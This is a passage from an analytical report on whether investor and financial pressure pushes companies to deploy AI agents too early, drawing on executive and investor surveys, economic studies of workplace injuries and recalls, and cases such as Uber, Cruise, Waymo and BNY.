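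Executives expect to wait longer for returns than investors do. Those in Deloitte's 2025 study typically reported two to four years before a satisfactory return. In a survey by the advisory firm Teneo, a majority of institutional investors thought the payoff was imminent, while most chief executives of large companies thought it would take longer, according to Business Report's *Survey finds a growing gap between AI enthusiasm and performance*. Fewer than half of the chief executives said their current projects had earned more than they cost. One would expect this difference in expectations to put pressure on executives, because those who promise a realistic date will sound slow to investors.

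Investors also want to hear about AI. In BCG's survey, 77% said it was critical for managers to have "a clear and authentic narrative" about their AI strategy, but only 57% thought companies did a good job of reporting their AI plans and results. A chief executive can meet this demand with a better presentation, as the skeptics would predict.

In the answer closest to a demand for speed, 61% of investors preferred companies to lead in AI rather than follow quickly behind. But only 22% regarded AI as a source of lasting competitive advantage, while 27% expected first movers to gain an advantage that would later disappear and 39% saw AI mainly as a way to become more efficient.

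These investors also care about readiness, however. At least 70% worried about whether companies had the data and technology to carry out their AI plans, and at least 70% about whether they had the people. If an insurer told these investors it was delaying an agent because its adjusters were not yet trained to review the agent's decisions, it would be addressing a concern they already have.

### Patience about profits

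Investors say they will accept lower profits to pay for AI. About seven in ten in BCG's survey would tolerate profit margins one to two percentage points lower for one or two years, and 41% would tolerate a drop of three to five points.

Even the smaller loss would pay for a great deal of testing. If our insurer has annual revenue of $1 billion, one to two points of margin would be $10 million to $20 million a year. In the release model described earlier, waiting until week 23 instead of week 16 cost the insurer $350,000, less than four-hundredths of a point. If investors mean what they say, few would sell their shares over a seven-week delay for testing.

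When BCG asked investors to choose between long-term growth and near-term earnings, nearly three times as many chose growth. BCG (2026) asked 151 American investors similar questions on June 22 and 23 for its *Investor Perspectives Series*.

| Investors' view | Worldwide, March–April 2026 | United States, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will improve company results within two years | 87% | 80% |
| Companies invest too aggressively in AI | 37% | 45% |
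| Companies invest too cautiously in AI | 22% | 15% |
| Companies should put long-term growth first | 37% | 28% |
| Companies should put near-term earnings first | 13% | 14% |
| Companies should deliver both | 50% | 58% |

In each poll, the largest group wanted companies to deliver both. Managers can rarely do that by waiting. To pay for an agent and still meet this year's earnings forecast, a company has to save money somewhere, and the agent itself is an obvious place to look. BCG's *Building Investor Confidence in AI Strategy* (2026), an article about the worldwide survey, describes investors as willing to back bold choices, "but not at the cost of financial discipline".

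In June, 79% of the American investors also supported companies that cut costs to strengthen near-term profits without reinvesting the savings, up from 70% in March. With about 150 people in each poll, the increase could be due to chance, but support was high in both months. This support may matter more for the safety of agents than impatience about AI does, because an insurer could please these investors by dismissing the adjusters who check an agent's decisions, even if it didn't launch the agent any earlier.

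Investors could still push companies to deploy agents too early even if they prefer long-term growth, as they say they do. Two-thirds of the people in BCG's worldwide survey typically hold investments for more than three years, and professional investors have reason to describe themselves as patient. In Stein's model, managers sacrifice long-term value to raise current earnings even when investors price shares correctly, because investors have to judge the business by those earnings. An investor who would willingly pay for testing may still mistake the lower earnings it causes for a sign that an insurer is badly run.

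BCG has a commercial interest in these findings too, because it advises companies on AI and on how to present their plans to shareholders. Its main recommendation is that companies give investors a clear account of the returns they expect.

### How much pressure chief executives feel

In BCG's AI Radar survey, published as *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), half of the 640 chief executives said their job stability depended on "getting AI investments and strategy right by 2026". A chief executive who fears for the job might launch an agent before the end of the year to meet that deadline, or might test it for longer because a public failure would also count as getting AI wrong.

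BCG measured pressure more directly by asking chief executives which statement best reflected how they felt about investing in AI. It reported how many chose confidence that the investment would pay off and how many chose feeling "pressured to act or risk falling behind".

| Chief executives in | Confident AI will pay off | Pressured to act or risk falling behind |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44% | 26% |
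| United States | 52% | 23% |
| Continental Europe | 61% | 19% |
| Japan | 70% | 20% |
| Greater China | 73% | 8% |
| India | 76% | 3% |

Even in Britain, only about a quarter of chief executives chose pressure, which in this question meant pressure from rivals. That share probably understates how many feel pressure, because those who felt both confident and pressured had to choose one. Their answers may also reflect what they were willing to admit. The World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026), a commentary on the same survey, describes optimism about AI as "a survival instinct for CEOs".

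Companies in the survey did not expect to be held to a short deadline either. If AI failed to produce the financial results they wanted within 12 months, 70% of respondents would stay the course or adjust their strategy, 24% would add resources or hire outside experts, and 6% would pull back. An insurer that can miss its target for a year without losing its budget has less reason to rush. But insurers in the survey expected to spend 1.9% of revenue on AI in 2026, up from 0.6% the year before, and boards may question spending that they overlooked when it was smaller.

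The strongest evidence against widespread pressure also comes from BCG. Michelman (2026), in *AI Isn't Keeping CEOs Up at Night*, reported that generating profit from AI ranked ninth among 11 possible sources of stress for chief executives, well below delivering growth, managing costs and meeting the board's expectations. Only about a quarter reported high or very high pressure from stakeholders to deliver profit from AI within six months. That question is close to what this report means by investor pressure because it concerns returns by a certain time, but stakeholders can include customers and employees as well as shareholders.

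The finding that chief executives are fairly calm about AI is more credible than the opposite would have been, because BCG would sell more advice if they were anxious. Michelman still used it to warn that boards, which had not yet included AI in chief executives' performance targets, soon would. The article does not give the number of chief executives surveyed.

Pressures that rank above AI can still affect decisions about AI. A board's expectations may include savings from agents, and a chief executive worried about costs may count on an agent to reduce them. If the insurer's chief executive has promised lower costs, the head of claims may feel pressure to deploy the agent even though nobody has asked either of them for a return on AI. If a quarter of large companies face strong pressure to show profit within six months, that is still enough to produce many early deployments.

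Polls with other sponsors found more pressure. In a 2025 Harris Poll survey for Dataiku, which sells software for building AI systems, about three-quarters of some 500 chief executives thought they could lose their jobs within two years if AI brought no measurable gains. In a survey the same year by Kyndryl, which runs companies' computer systems, about three in five of 3,700 business leaders felt more pressure to prove a return on AI than they had a year earlier. Both sponsors sell help with producing such returns. Kyndryl's question also measured the change in pressure rather than its level, so someone who felt almost none in 2024 could truthfully report more in 2025.

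Most leaders in Forrester's latest survey expected larger budgets, which gives no sign that boards have run out of patience. A larger budget can pay for more reviewers or more agents, so it does not show whether companies will deploy agents carefully.

### What technology leaders report

Technology leaders are closer to the deployments than chief executives are, and they report more strain. In the KPMG survey that Goldstein cited, 62% of American technology leaders said they had made trade-offs, including in security, under pressure to deliver quickly and cheaply.

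The figure does not show where the pressure came from. It could have come from shareholders, a rival's product, a budget the technology leader had agreed to, or colleagues in sales who wanted a new feature. The figure also covers all kinds of technology projects, so some of the trade-offs may not involve agents. A trade-off can also be sensible, as when a team skips a costly security review for a tool that holds no customer data. KPMG sells services for managing technology risk, which gives it a reason to publicize such trade-offs.

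Another result suggests that hurrying does not necessarily get technology into full use. KPMG's *US Technology Survey report* (2026) found that the share of companies describing their technology as "fully scaled" had fallen from 25% to 10% in a year. Companies probably didn't dismantle that much technology, but instead took on new AI projects that are still unfinished, or changed what they mean by "fully scaled" because of AI. Either way, most respondents still regard the work as incomplete, which fits the view that organizations move slowly. Early deployment is still possible, since an agent that handles claims in one region can harm customers there long before the company considers it fully scaled.

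The survey by Logicalis, an IT services company, comes closest to measuring premature deployment. 51% of the chief information officers surveyed said that AI implementation was too fast. Their opinion deserves more weight than that of investors or chief executives because they usually know more about what their systems can do and which checks are missing. But "too fast" could mean that agents go live before passing their tests, that new tools arrive faster than staff can learn them, or that the budget has not kept up. Only the first is clearly premature deployment. Logicalis also gains if companies conclude that they need outside help.

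None of these surveys links an answer to a particular agent, its test results or the date it went live. A chief information officer who says AI is moving too fast may work at a company with no agents in core processes, while one who is satisfied with the pace may have approved a dangerous agent. People's accounts of their own motives are also unreliable. An executive who rushed a launch to meet an earnings target may remember believing in the product, and one whose agent failed has an incentive to blame the board. Technology chiefs are also biased toward caution because companies tend to blame them when AI goes wrong, so they may want more time regardless of the test results.

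## What other industries and earlier technology booms show

Economists have checked whether injuries and product recalls in older industries become more common when earnings or money are tight. Survey answers cannot show whether such pressure changes what companies do. Shareholders find it hard to see how much a company spends on safety, just as they do with spending on tests of an AI agent.

### Earnings targets and workplace injuries

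Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied companies that met or just beat analysts' earnings forecasts. Such companies manipulate their earnings more often than companies that beat forecasts comfortably, so many of them probably strained to meet the forecast. Caskey and Ozel combined the companies' financial data with injury records from individual stores and factories. The sample had 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 companies and excluded financial firms and regulated industries, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

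Injury rates were about 12% higher at companies that met or just beat forecasts than at other companies, with estimates ranging from 5% to 15%. OHS Insider reported that about one worker in 24 was injured each year at the first group, compared with one in 27 at the others. That is roughly one extra injury a year for every 216 workers.

The two researchers described the likely causes in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). At companies that narrowly met their earnings targets, injuries were more common where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and where employees produced more. The link between meeting targets and injuries was weaker where others make managers pay attention to injuries sooner: in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and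 at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

Companies that beat forecasts comfortably had fewer injuries than those that barely beat them. This is evidence against another explanation for the pattern, that a rush of orders might both lift earnings just past the forecast and exhaust the staff. If that were the cause, the companies that beat forecasts comfortably should have had even more injuries. However, Caskey and Ozel could not observe managers' motives. Their comparison group also includes companies that cut safety spending and still missed their targets, which may make the effect look smaller than it is.

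Even if earnings pressure caused the whole 12% difference, it would account for only about one in nine injuries at the companies that just reached their forecasts. If the same proportion held for AI agents, an insurer that would normally wrongly refuse 100 claims would refuse 112 under pressure, and nobody could say which 12 were due to it. A study can therefore show that pressure makes failures more common without showing what caused any particular failure.

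### Debt, cash and product recalls

Lenders are investors too, and a company in debt may lack the money for safety even if its managers want to spend it. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, analyzed 43,721 yearly injury records from 25,380 American workplaces between 2002 and 2009. In simplified form, their main equation is

injury rate(t) = β·debt(t−1) + workplace effect + industry-and-year effect + state-and-year effect + other factors

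Here *debt* is the parent company's debt as a share of its assets, and β measures how much last year's debt predicts this year's injuries. Including a workplace effect means comparing each site with itself at other times, as the company effect in Li's study of earnings calls does for companies.

A rise in debt of one standard deviation, or about 22% of assets, preceded a 5.6% rise in the injury rate. A site with 1,000 employees working average hours would go from about 42 injuries a year to 45. Debt in either of the previous two years predicted injuries but later debt did not, so injuries are less likely to have caused the debt. Companies with more cash also had fewer injuries, but this relationship disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time.

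They did not regard the debt result as strong evidence of causation, so they also studied three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, the United States temporarily let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In 2007 and 2008, credit markets froze, which hurt companies whose debt happened to be falling due.
- Between 2002 and 2009, oil prices rose from about $25 a barrel to more than $130 and fell back to the $40s, which changed how much oil producers could spend at their factories outside the oil business.

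Each time, Cohn and Wardlaw compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. Injuries generally fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it. A one standard deviation increase in cash flow reduced the injury rate by an estimated 8.4% to 11.9%. The oil test provides limited evidence because it covers only 150 affected workplaces owned by 19 companies. Injury rates at affected companies might also have already been on a different trend, but that would have had to produce the same pattern in all three tests by coincidence.

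Being short of money is different from having impatient shareholders, so these results apply best to companies that must borrow or sell stock to pay for AI, and poorly to an insurer with plenty of cash. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) comes closer to investor pressure because it examines companies that had broken a condition of a loan, which allows lenders to intervene. Workplace safety got worse after the breach, which the paper attributes to the cost cutting that lenders demand.

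Financial pressure can also hurt customers. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or closer to financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. The paper supports a causal link with evidence from two sudden industry-wide falls in cash flow. It also found that companies with more debt due at the start of the financial crisis went on to have more recalls, which supports the same link.

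A defective product is a better parallel to a faulty claims agent than an injured employee is. But researchers can count recalls only after companies announce them, and Xie (2021), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing*, found that companies with debt coming due delayed vehicle safety recalls. Recall counts may therefore understate the harm at these companies. Similarly, a company under financial pressure that reports few problems with its agents may just be slow to report them.

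### Studies that point the other way

Not every study finds that financial pressure harms safety. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 2003 paper by Filer and Golbe, in which companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. This fits Michael Jensen's argument that debt forces managers to run a company efficiently, since a well-run factory may also be a safe one. Cohn and Wardlaw object that the sample was small, that the paper did not compare each company with itself over time, and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule. These objections are fair, but inspectors record violations, while employers keep the injury logs that Cohn and Wardlaw relied on, and a company under pressure may underreport injuries.

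*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, by Bradley, Mao and Zhang, poses the more serious challenge. It found that companies followed by more stock analysts had lower injury rates, even though analysts' forecasts create the pressure in Caskey and Ozel's study. These companies also invested more in safety, were more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to it, and discussed it more often on earnings calls. The published version adds that the association was stronger at companies with weak internal governance and in industries with few unions, where employees had the least other protection.

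Both results can be true. Analysts set a target that managers may cut corners to reach, but they also scrutinize the company. A company with many analysts may be safer in most years and still take more risks in a year when it is about to miss a forecast by a cent. For AI agents, the effect of investor attention would then depend on what investors ask. If analysts ask only what share of claims the agent settles, they give managers a target without examining how the company meets it.

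A study of American mines separates the effect of having too little money from the effect of being eager to produce. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses swings in world metal prices, which individual mines do not control. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and safety violations rose substantially, even though the mine had more money. When a price change gave a mine extra cash without making its own production more valuable, injuries fell. Money helps safety, but when prices are high a mine gives up more revenue for each hour it spends on precautions, and that effect was larger.

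A mine with a high metal price resembles an AI company with a high cost of delay in the release model described earlier. Such a company may hurry because it has a lot to gain, even if it has no debt, has missed no forecasts and faces no demands from investors.

In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that injury rates fell after private equity firms bought listed companies. They argued that leaving the stock market had relieved short-term pressure. Buyouts usually add debt, which should have raised injury rates, so this relief must have reduced injuries by more than the debt increased them, unless the new owners simply managed the companies better.

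### Uber's fatal crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier path each time the classification changed. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's operators had encountered them on the road. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second in such cases to avoid braking for false alarms, and not to brake hard afterward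 if a crash had become unavoidable. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere.

That left the operator to prevent the crash, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of safeguards against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture.

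Uber had reduced its oversight a few months before. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, used two people per car. Uber's driverless-car division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phone use, but supervisors still rarely checked the in-car videos.

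There is a strong case that Uber was testing on public roads too early, or at least with too little oversight, because the missing precautions were cheap and Uber knew about them. When it resumed testing nine months after the crash, it put a second person back in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed cameras that alert a supervisor when an operator looks away. In a simulation of the crash, newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

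The motive is much less clear. Uber told the NTSB that using one operator per car was an operational decision that let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made the recording job easier. None of the NTSB's findings concerns investors. In a separate statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg blamed overconfidence, writing that Uber had dropped the second operator because the tests were going so well.

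Days after the crash, however, *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018), in the New York Times, reported that the cars needed frequent human intervention. It also reported that managers were under pressure to offer driverless rides by the end of the year and wanted to give Uber's chief executive a smooth demonstration ride that April. Wanting to impress the chief executive suggests career pressure inside the company. It would count as investor pressure only if the chief executive needed the program to impress shareholders. Uber was then preparing to sell its stock to the public, which makes that motive plausible but doesn't establish it.

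### Cruise and the limits of an internal investigation

Cruise, the driverless taxi company that General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, had its worst accident on October 2, 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging.

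GM and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with another California regulator, drew on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current or former employees and contractors. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials on October 3. Cruise played or tried to play the full video for regulators, but poor internet connections probably interrupted it in three meetings, and Cruise did not point out the dragging. But employees said they fully discussed the dragging that day with San Francisco's transport, police and fire agencies. Executives were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision. The lawyers did not find that anyone had deliberately misled regulators. They blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward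 regulators.

All of this concerns what Cruise disclosed after the accident. The lawyers explicitly excluded the cars' safety from their review, so their report cannot establish that Cruise deployed them too early. According to the report, the accident was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles.

The report also reveals little about pressure from GM. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's and almost nothing about dealings between the two companies. GM was also Quinn Emanuel's client. The firm did note that Cruise largely operated independently of GM, which owned about 79% of it.

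News coverage may give readers a different impression. Luu compared five news stories with the report and concluded that the writers of four had probably not read it. Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) noted that the crisis undercut GM chief executive Mary Barra's vision of turning the carmaker into a transportation company of the future. That shows Cruise mattered to GM's strategy, but it doesn't show that GM told Cruise to hurry.

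Some evidence suggests that GM itself was ambitious for Cruise. It told investors in 2021 that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, and its annual report for 2022 said Cruise aimed to deliver its services "as soon as possible", with safety deciding the pace. In *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (2023), the New York Times reported that insiders blamed a culture of speed and a wish to beat Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. If they were right, competition explains Cruise's haste at least as well as pressure from GM's shareholders does. GM's financial discipline was clearer in December 2024, when it stopped paying for the taxis, as skeptics would expect of an owner dissatisfied with its returns.

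### Waymo and a patient parent

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, and its parent company had the money to wait until 2020 to open a driverless service to the public. It now provides more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's own analyses have found that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. By the standard of the RAND study of driverless cars, keeping these taxis off the road until they were perfect would have led to more injuries than letting them operate.

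Waymo's patience did not remove every fault. In May 2025, the company recalled the software in about 1,200 cars because some had hit gates, chains and similar barriers. In December 2025, it announced another recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, even though school buses are common on city streets. Waymo expanded in stages, as the insurer could with its agent. It opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, about five years after opening its driverless service.

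Alphabet's patience may help explain the difference between Waymo and its two rivals, but three companies are too few to separate its effect from other influences. Waymo also had a head start of several years and different technology, and Cruise had a large, profitable parent as well. Waymo has taken money from outside investors since 2020, so it depends on their patience as well as Alphabet's. If its owners started asking for faster growth, Waymo would become a useful test of how financial pressure affects deployment.

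### Late Christmas orders in 1999

During the dot-com boom, investors rewarded online retailers for growth in customers and sales long before they expected profits. In the 1999 holiday season, several retailers took more orders than they could deliver, and Toysrus.com told some customers just before Christmas that their toys would be late.

In July 2000, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that seven companies, including Toysrus.com, Macys.com, KBkids.com and CDnow, had agreed to pay about $1.5 million in total to settle charges that they had promised shipping dates they could not meet or had failed to give proper notice of delays. American sellers must have a reasonable basis for the shipping dates they promise. If they cannot meet a date, they must tell the customer and offer a refund.

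The websites mostly worked. They could accept thousands of extra orders in an hour, but a warehouse needed months to hire and train people to pack them. An insurer could make the same mistake by giving an AI agent every new claim before the company has enough adjusters to handle the appeals.

The settlements do not show why the retailers overpromised. CDnow was short of cash and needed a buyer, so investors' demands may have influenced it. But the Original Honey Baked Ham Company of Georgia, another of the seven, was a family business with no share price to support. The retailers may have overpromised because any shop wants to sell as much as it can before Christmas.

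### The railway boom of the 1840s

British investors put large sums into railway shares in the mid-1840s, and the network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to about 6,000 in 1850. The larger network would have had more accidents even if the railways had been just as safe as before. To test whether financial pressure affected safety, historians would have to compare accident rates at companies that were short of money with rates at financially sounder companies running similar lines.

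The best-known engineering failure of the railway boom does not show that financial pressure led companies to open lines too early. In May 1847, a cast-iron girder of the new Dee Bridge at Chester broke under a passenger train, and five people died. The bridge had been open for about six months, and a government inspector had approved it. Investigators for the Railway Commissioners attributed the collapse to the weakness of the girder. Robert Stephenson, who designed the bridge, argued that the train had derailed and struck the girder. A royal commission then spent two years studying iron in railway structures, because engineers did not know enough about how iron beams behaved under moving loads.

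The record of this case suggests that ignorance was the cause, and offers no support for a link between finance and safety. Investors' enthusiasm may still have encouraged companies to build faster than engineers could learn.

### The cases against the four questions

The table applies the four questions for blaming financial pressure to each case.

| Case | Did the system cause the failure? | Was there a standard or a warning? | Did the company lack a standard, or override one? | Do records tie this to demands for returns? |
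|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Partly, along with the operator | Yes, including 18 breaches of the phone rule | Yes, it had no safety plan and removed the second operator | No, only to a wish to run more test cars |
| Cruise, 2023 | Partly, since it dragged the pedestrian after another car hit her | Outside the lawyers' review | Outside the lawyers' review | No |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Yes | Yes, the law on stopping for school buses | Not established | No |
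| Online retailers, 1999 | No, order fulfillment fell short | Yes, the federal shipping rule | Yes, according to the FTC's charges | No |
| Dee Bridge, 1847 | Yes, according to the investigators | Yes, a government inspection | No, the inspector had approved the bridge | No |

Only Uber comes close to a proven premature deployment, and no case passes the fourth question. That is weaker evidence against the investor-pressure view than it seems, because none of these investigations set out to study investors. The NTSB looks for ways to prevent crashes, the FTC enforces shipping rules, and Quinn Emanuel's task was to review disclosures. Investigators who don't request board minutes would miss any demand for returns recorded there.

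### Why famous failures are a biased sample

Uber and Cruise are in the table because their cars hurt people. The NTSB counted 62 developers with permits to test driverless cars in California in 2019, and discussions like this one usually leave out most of them. Some may have tested carefully under just as much financial pressure, and others may have taken the same risks as Uber and been lucky.

Booms make the bias worse because they put almost every company under pressure. Suppose 90 of 100 companies in a boom have impatient investors, and this pressure has no effect on safety. About nine in ten failures will still happen at those companies, and a journalist who investigates one of these failures will probably find an anxious email about money. To learn whether pressure matters, researchers have to compare failure rates at companies with and without it, which requires data on companies where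 nothing went wrong.

Choosing booms with famous accidents also biases the comparison, making financial excess look more dangerous to the public than it is. Such a selection leaves out the fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s, which ruined many investors but is remembered for bankruptcies rather than accidents.

The statistical studies largely avoid this problem because they include workplaces with no injuries. Almost 30% of the yearly records in Cohn and Wardlaw's sample showed no injuries. On whether pressure does harm, these studies deserve more weight than the cases, although the cases better show how a precaution disappears. A fair study of driverless cars would record the funding, deadlines and number of operators per car for all 62 developers before looking at which had crashed.

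### How agents differ from cars, websites and factories

The studies of injuries and recalls cover industries with established precautions, where a cut in training or maintenance departs from normal practice. Companies have no comparable history with AI agents. An insurer may skip a test because it doesn't know the test is needed, and a researcher would have trouble distinguishing that from a deliberate cut.

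Harm from agents also often takes longer to appear. People knew within hours that Uber's car had killed someone, but a wrongly refused insurance claim can go unnoticed for a year. Under Stein's model, companies would therefore be more tempted to deploy a claims agent early than a car. However, an agent's error usually does less harm, and an insurer can still pay a claim it wrongly refused.

Uber and Cruise developed the systems they put on the road, whereas an insurer usually buys its AI agent from a supplier. The insurer therefore knows less about the system's faults, and pressure from the supplier's investors reaches it only indirectly.

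Self-driving cars also face more public investigation than AI agents do. The NTSB published its account of Uber's staffing, training and software, and California had the power to take Cruise's cars off the road. Few authorities have similar powers over an AI agent that handles insurance claims, and an insurer that quietly withdraws one may never have to explain why.

An adjuster who reviews automated decisions also has more time to step in than the operator of a self-driving car. Uber's operator had a few seconds to act, while an adjuster can hold a refusal overnight, or reopen last week's, if the insurer has kept enough adjusters to do it. But according to research the NTSB reviewed, people get worse at noticing an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer. An adjuster who has approved 500 correct decisions in a row is as prone to this as a driver on a familiar route.

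## What companies disclose about agents in core processes

Few authorities investigate AI agents, so outsiders rely mainly on what companies choose to publish. Surveys and earnings calls show how many companies use AI, but they provide little information about how many let agents act in core processes, and even less about how well those agents perform.

### How far AI has spread

In the Census Bureau's latest business survey, 25.0% of American establishments used AI and 28.2% expected to use it within six months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share had stayed between 17% and 20% (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). Use is now 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months ago. Businesses may be in a hurry, or the tools may have been easier to use than they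 expected.

Larger companies are further along. Use among American companies with at least 250 employees rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August, according to Census figures cited in *Unmitigated?*, a study of large companies' disclosures (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026).

Most of this use is outside core processes. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes answers to extra questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026, when about 18% of firms used AI. Of those firms, 52% (about 9% of all firms) used it in sales and marketing, the most common function. They were least likely to use it in production, distribution and sourcing. Two-thirds used AI only to help people with tasks, and most of the firms that had replaced tasks had replaced only a few. About 117,000 businesses answered, only around 10% of those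 asked, so the figures may be skewed if keen users of AI were more likely to reply.

AI can also enter a core process without a formal launch. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, including some that had not adopted it themselves. For example, an adjuster might paste a claim into a chatbot that the insurer has never tested for claims handling.

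These surveys measure AI use in general, so an agent that pays claims counts the same as a chatbot that drafts advertisements. McKinsey did ask about agents in its survey, and 40% of large companies were scaling them somewhere in the business. Nobody has published a reliable count of companies whose agents act alone in core processes. The Census answers suggest there were few such companies in early 2026.

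### Evidence from 340,361 earnings calls

Rice and Guerrini (2026), economists at the Central Bank of Ireland and the European Central Bank, studied what happens to listed companies after they start using AI in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*. They searched transcripts of 340,361 earnings calls from 2010 to 2025 for AI terms, then used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge whether each matching sentence showed that the company was using, testing or investing in AI. A trucking company's statement that it had deployed AI models to improve freight flows counted, but a remark that everybody was thinking about AI did not. The model agreed with human labels on 87.2% of 500 test sentences.

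The study classified a company as an adopter once it had made such statements in two consecutive quarters, and kept that classification from then on. An insurer that met this test would therefore count as an adopter even if it later withdrew its claims agent after a failure or never took the agent beyond a pilot.

Companies increasingly describe using AI in their own operations. In 2015, about 80% of those that reported using AI put it into products or features for customers. By the end of 2025, 46% described both product and internal uses, and about 20% described internal uses alone. Internal use includes back-office work, which would cover a claims agent, but also ordinary productivity tools.

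To estimate the effects, Rice and Guerrini matched 1,296 AI adopters with similar non-adopters in the same sectors. The table shows the percentage-point difference in annual growth between adopters and their matches.

| Growth in | Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 | After its release |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.34 (may be chance) | −0.69 |
| Revenue | −1.75 | +0.73 (may be chance) |
| Revenue per employee | −1.44 | +1.59 (weak evidence) |

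Since ChatGPT's release, a company that would have grown from 10,000 to 10,200 employees in a year without adopting AI would have reached only about 10,130 with it. Rice and Guerrini interpret this slower growth as a sign that generative AI has begun to replace labor and produce its first productivity gains.

Another possible explanation is that companies slowed hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, as many executives say they have. Some may have planned to restructure anyway, which the matching cannot rule out if the plans were private. Revenue per employee would also rise for a while if an insurer dismissed the adjusters who check its agent, because the savings would appear before anyone discovered the wrongly refused claims. The study has no data on errors, so it cannot distinguish productive agents from those deployed too early.

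These results are compatible with Li's finding that talk about AI does not lead companies to hire more AI staff. A company can buy its AI without hiring more AI staff and still slow its other hiring.

### BNY's digital employees

The American bank BNY has published more than most companies about using agents in a core process. Its "digital employees" check payments and repair code, among other tasks, according to American Banker's *BNY moves quickly to adopt AI solutions, platforms*. The payment agents identify problems with stuck transactions, according to Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward*.

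BNY had more than 100 digital employees in October 2025 and about 140 by the end of March 2026, according to American Banker's *BNY CEO says AI is a jobs creator, not a destroyer*. A digital employee can run autonomously or semi-autonomously and can be a bundle of agents with its own login and email address, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025), so these figures are not counts of agents. Each digital employee reports to a human manager who oversees its work, according to Business Chief's *BNY CEO*. The bank's head of payment operations oversees nine, along with thousands of people, according to NASCUS's *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (2026). She presumably delegates most of the checking, but the number of managers is a poor guide to how many decisions anyone reviews.

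Some banks show signs of deploying agents carefully. According to Forrester, BNY trained its staff and built a shared AI platform before it put autonomous agents into core operations. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) describes agents that do back-office work with limited autonomy at BNY and the Singaporean bank DBS.

There are also signs that BNY faces demand for returns from AI. On an analyst call in January 2026, its chief financial officer, Dermot McDonogh, was asked what the digital employees meant for cost savings. He said the fall in BNY's workforce, from about 53,400 in 2023 to 48,100, was "not really anything to do with AI yet". In BNY's *Annual Report 2025*, the chief executive told shareholders that the bank's AI teams were "moving from access to results" and that its operations and risk leaders were building controls into digital workflows. BNY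 also reported record profits for 2025, so it was not short of money for testing. This evidence does not show that BNY deployed an agent too early.

### Other named rollouts

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), which proposes standard disclosures, cites company statements about two other rollouts. At DBS, about 1,500 employees use agents that draft corporate credit assessments. The payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes each week after people review them.

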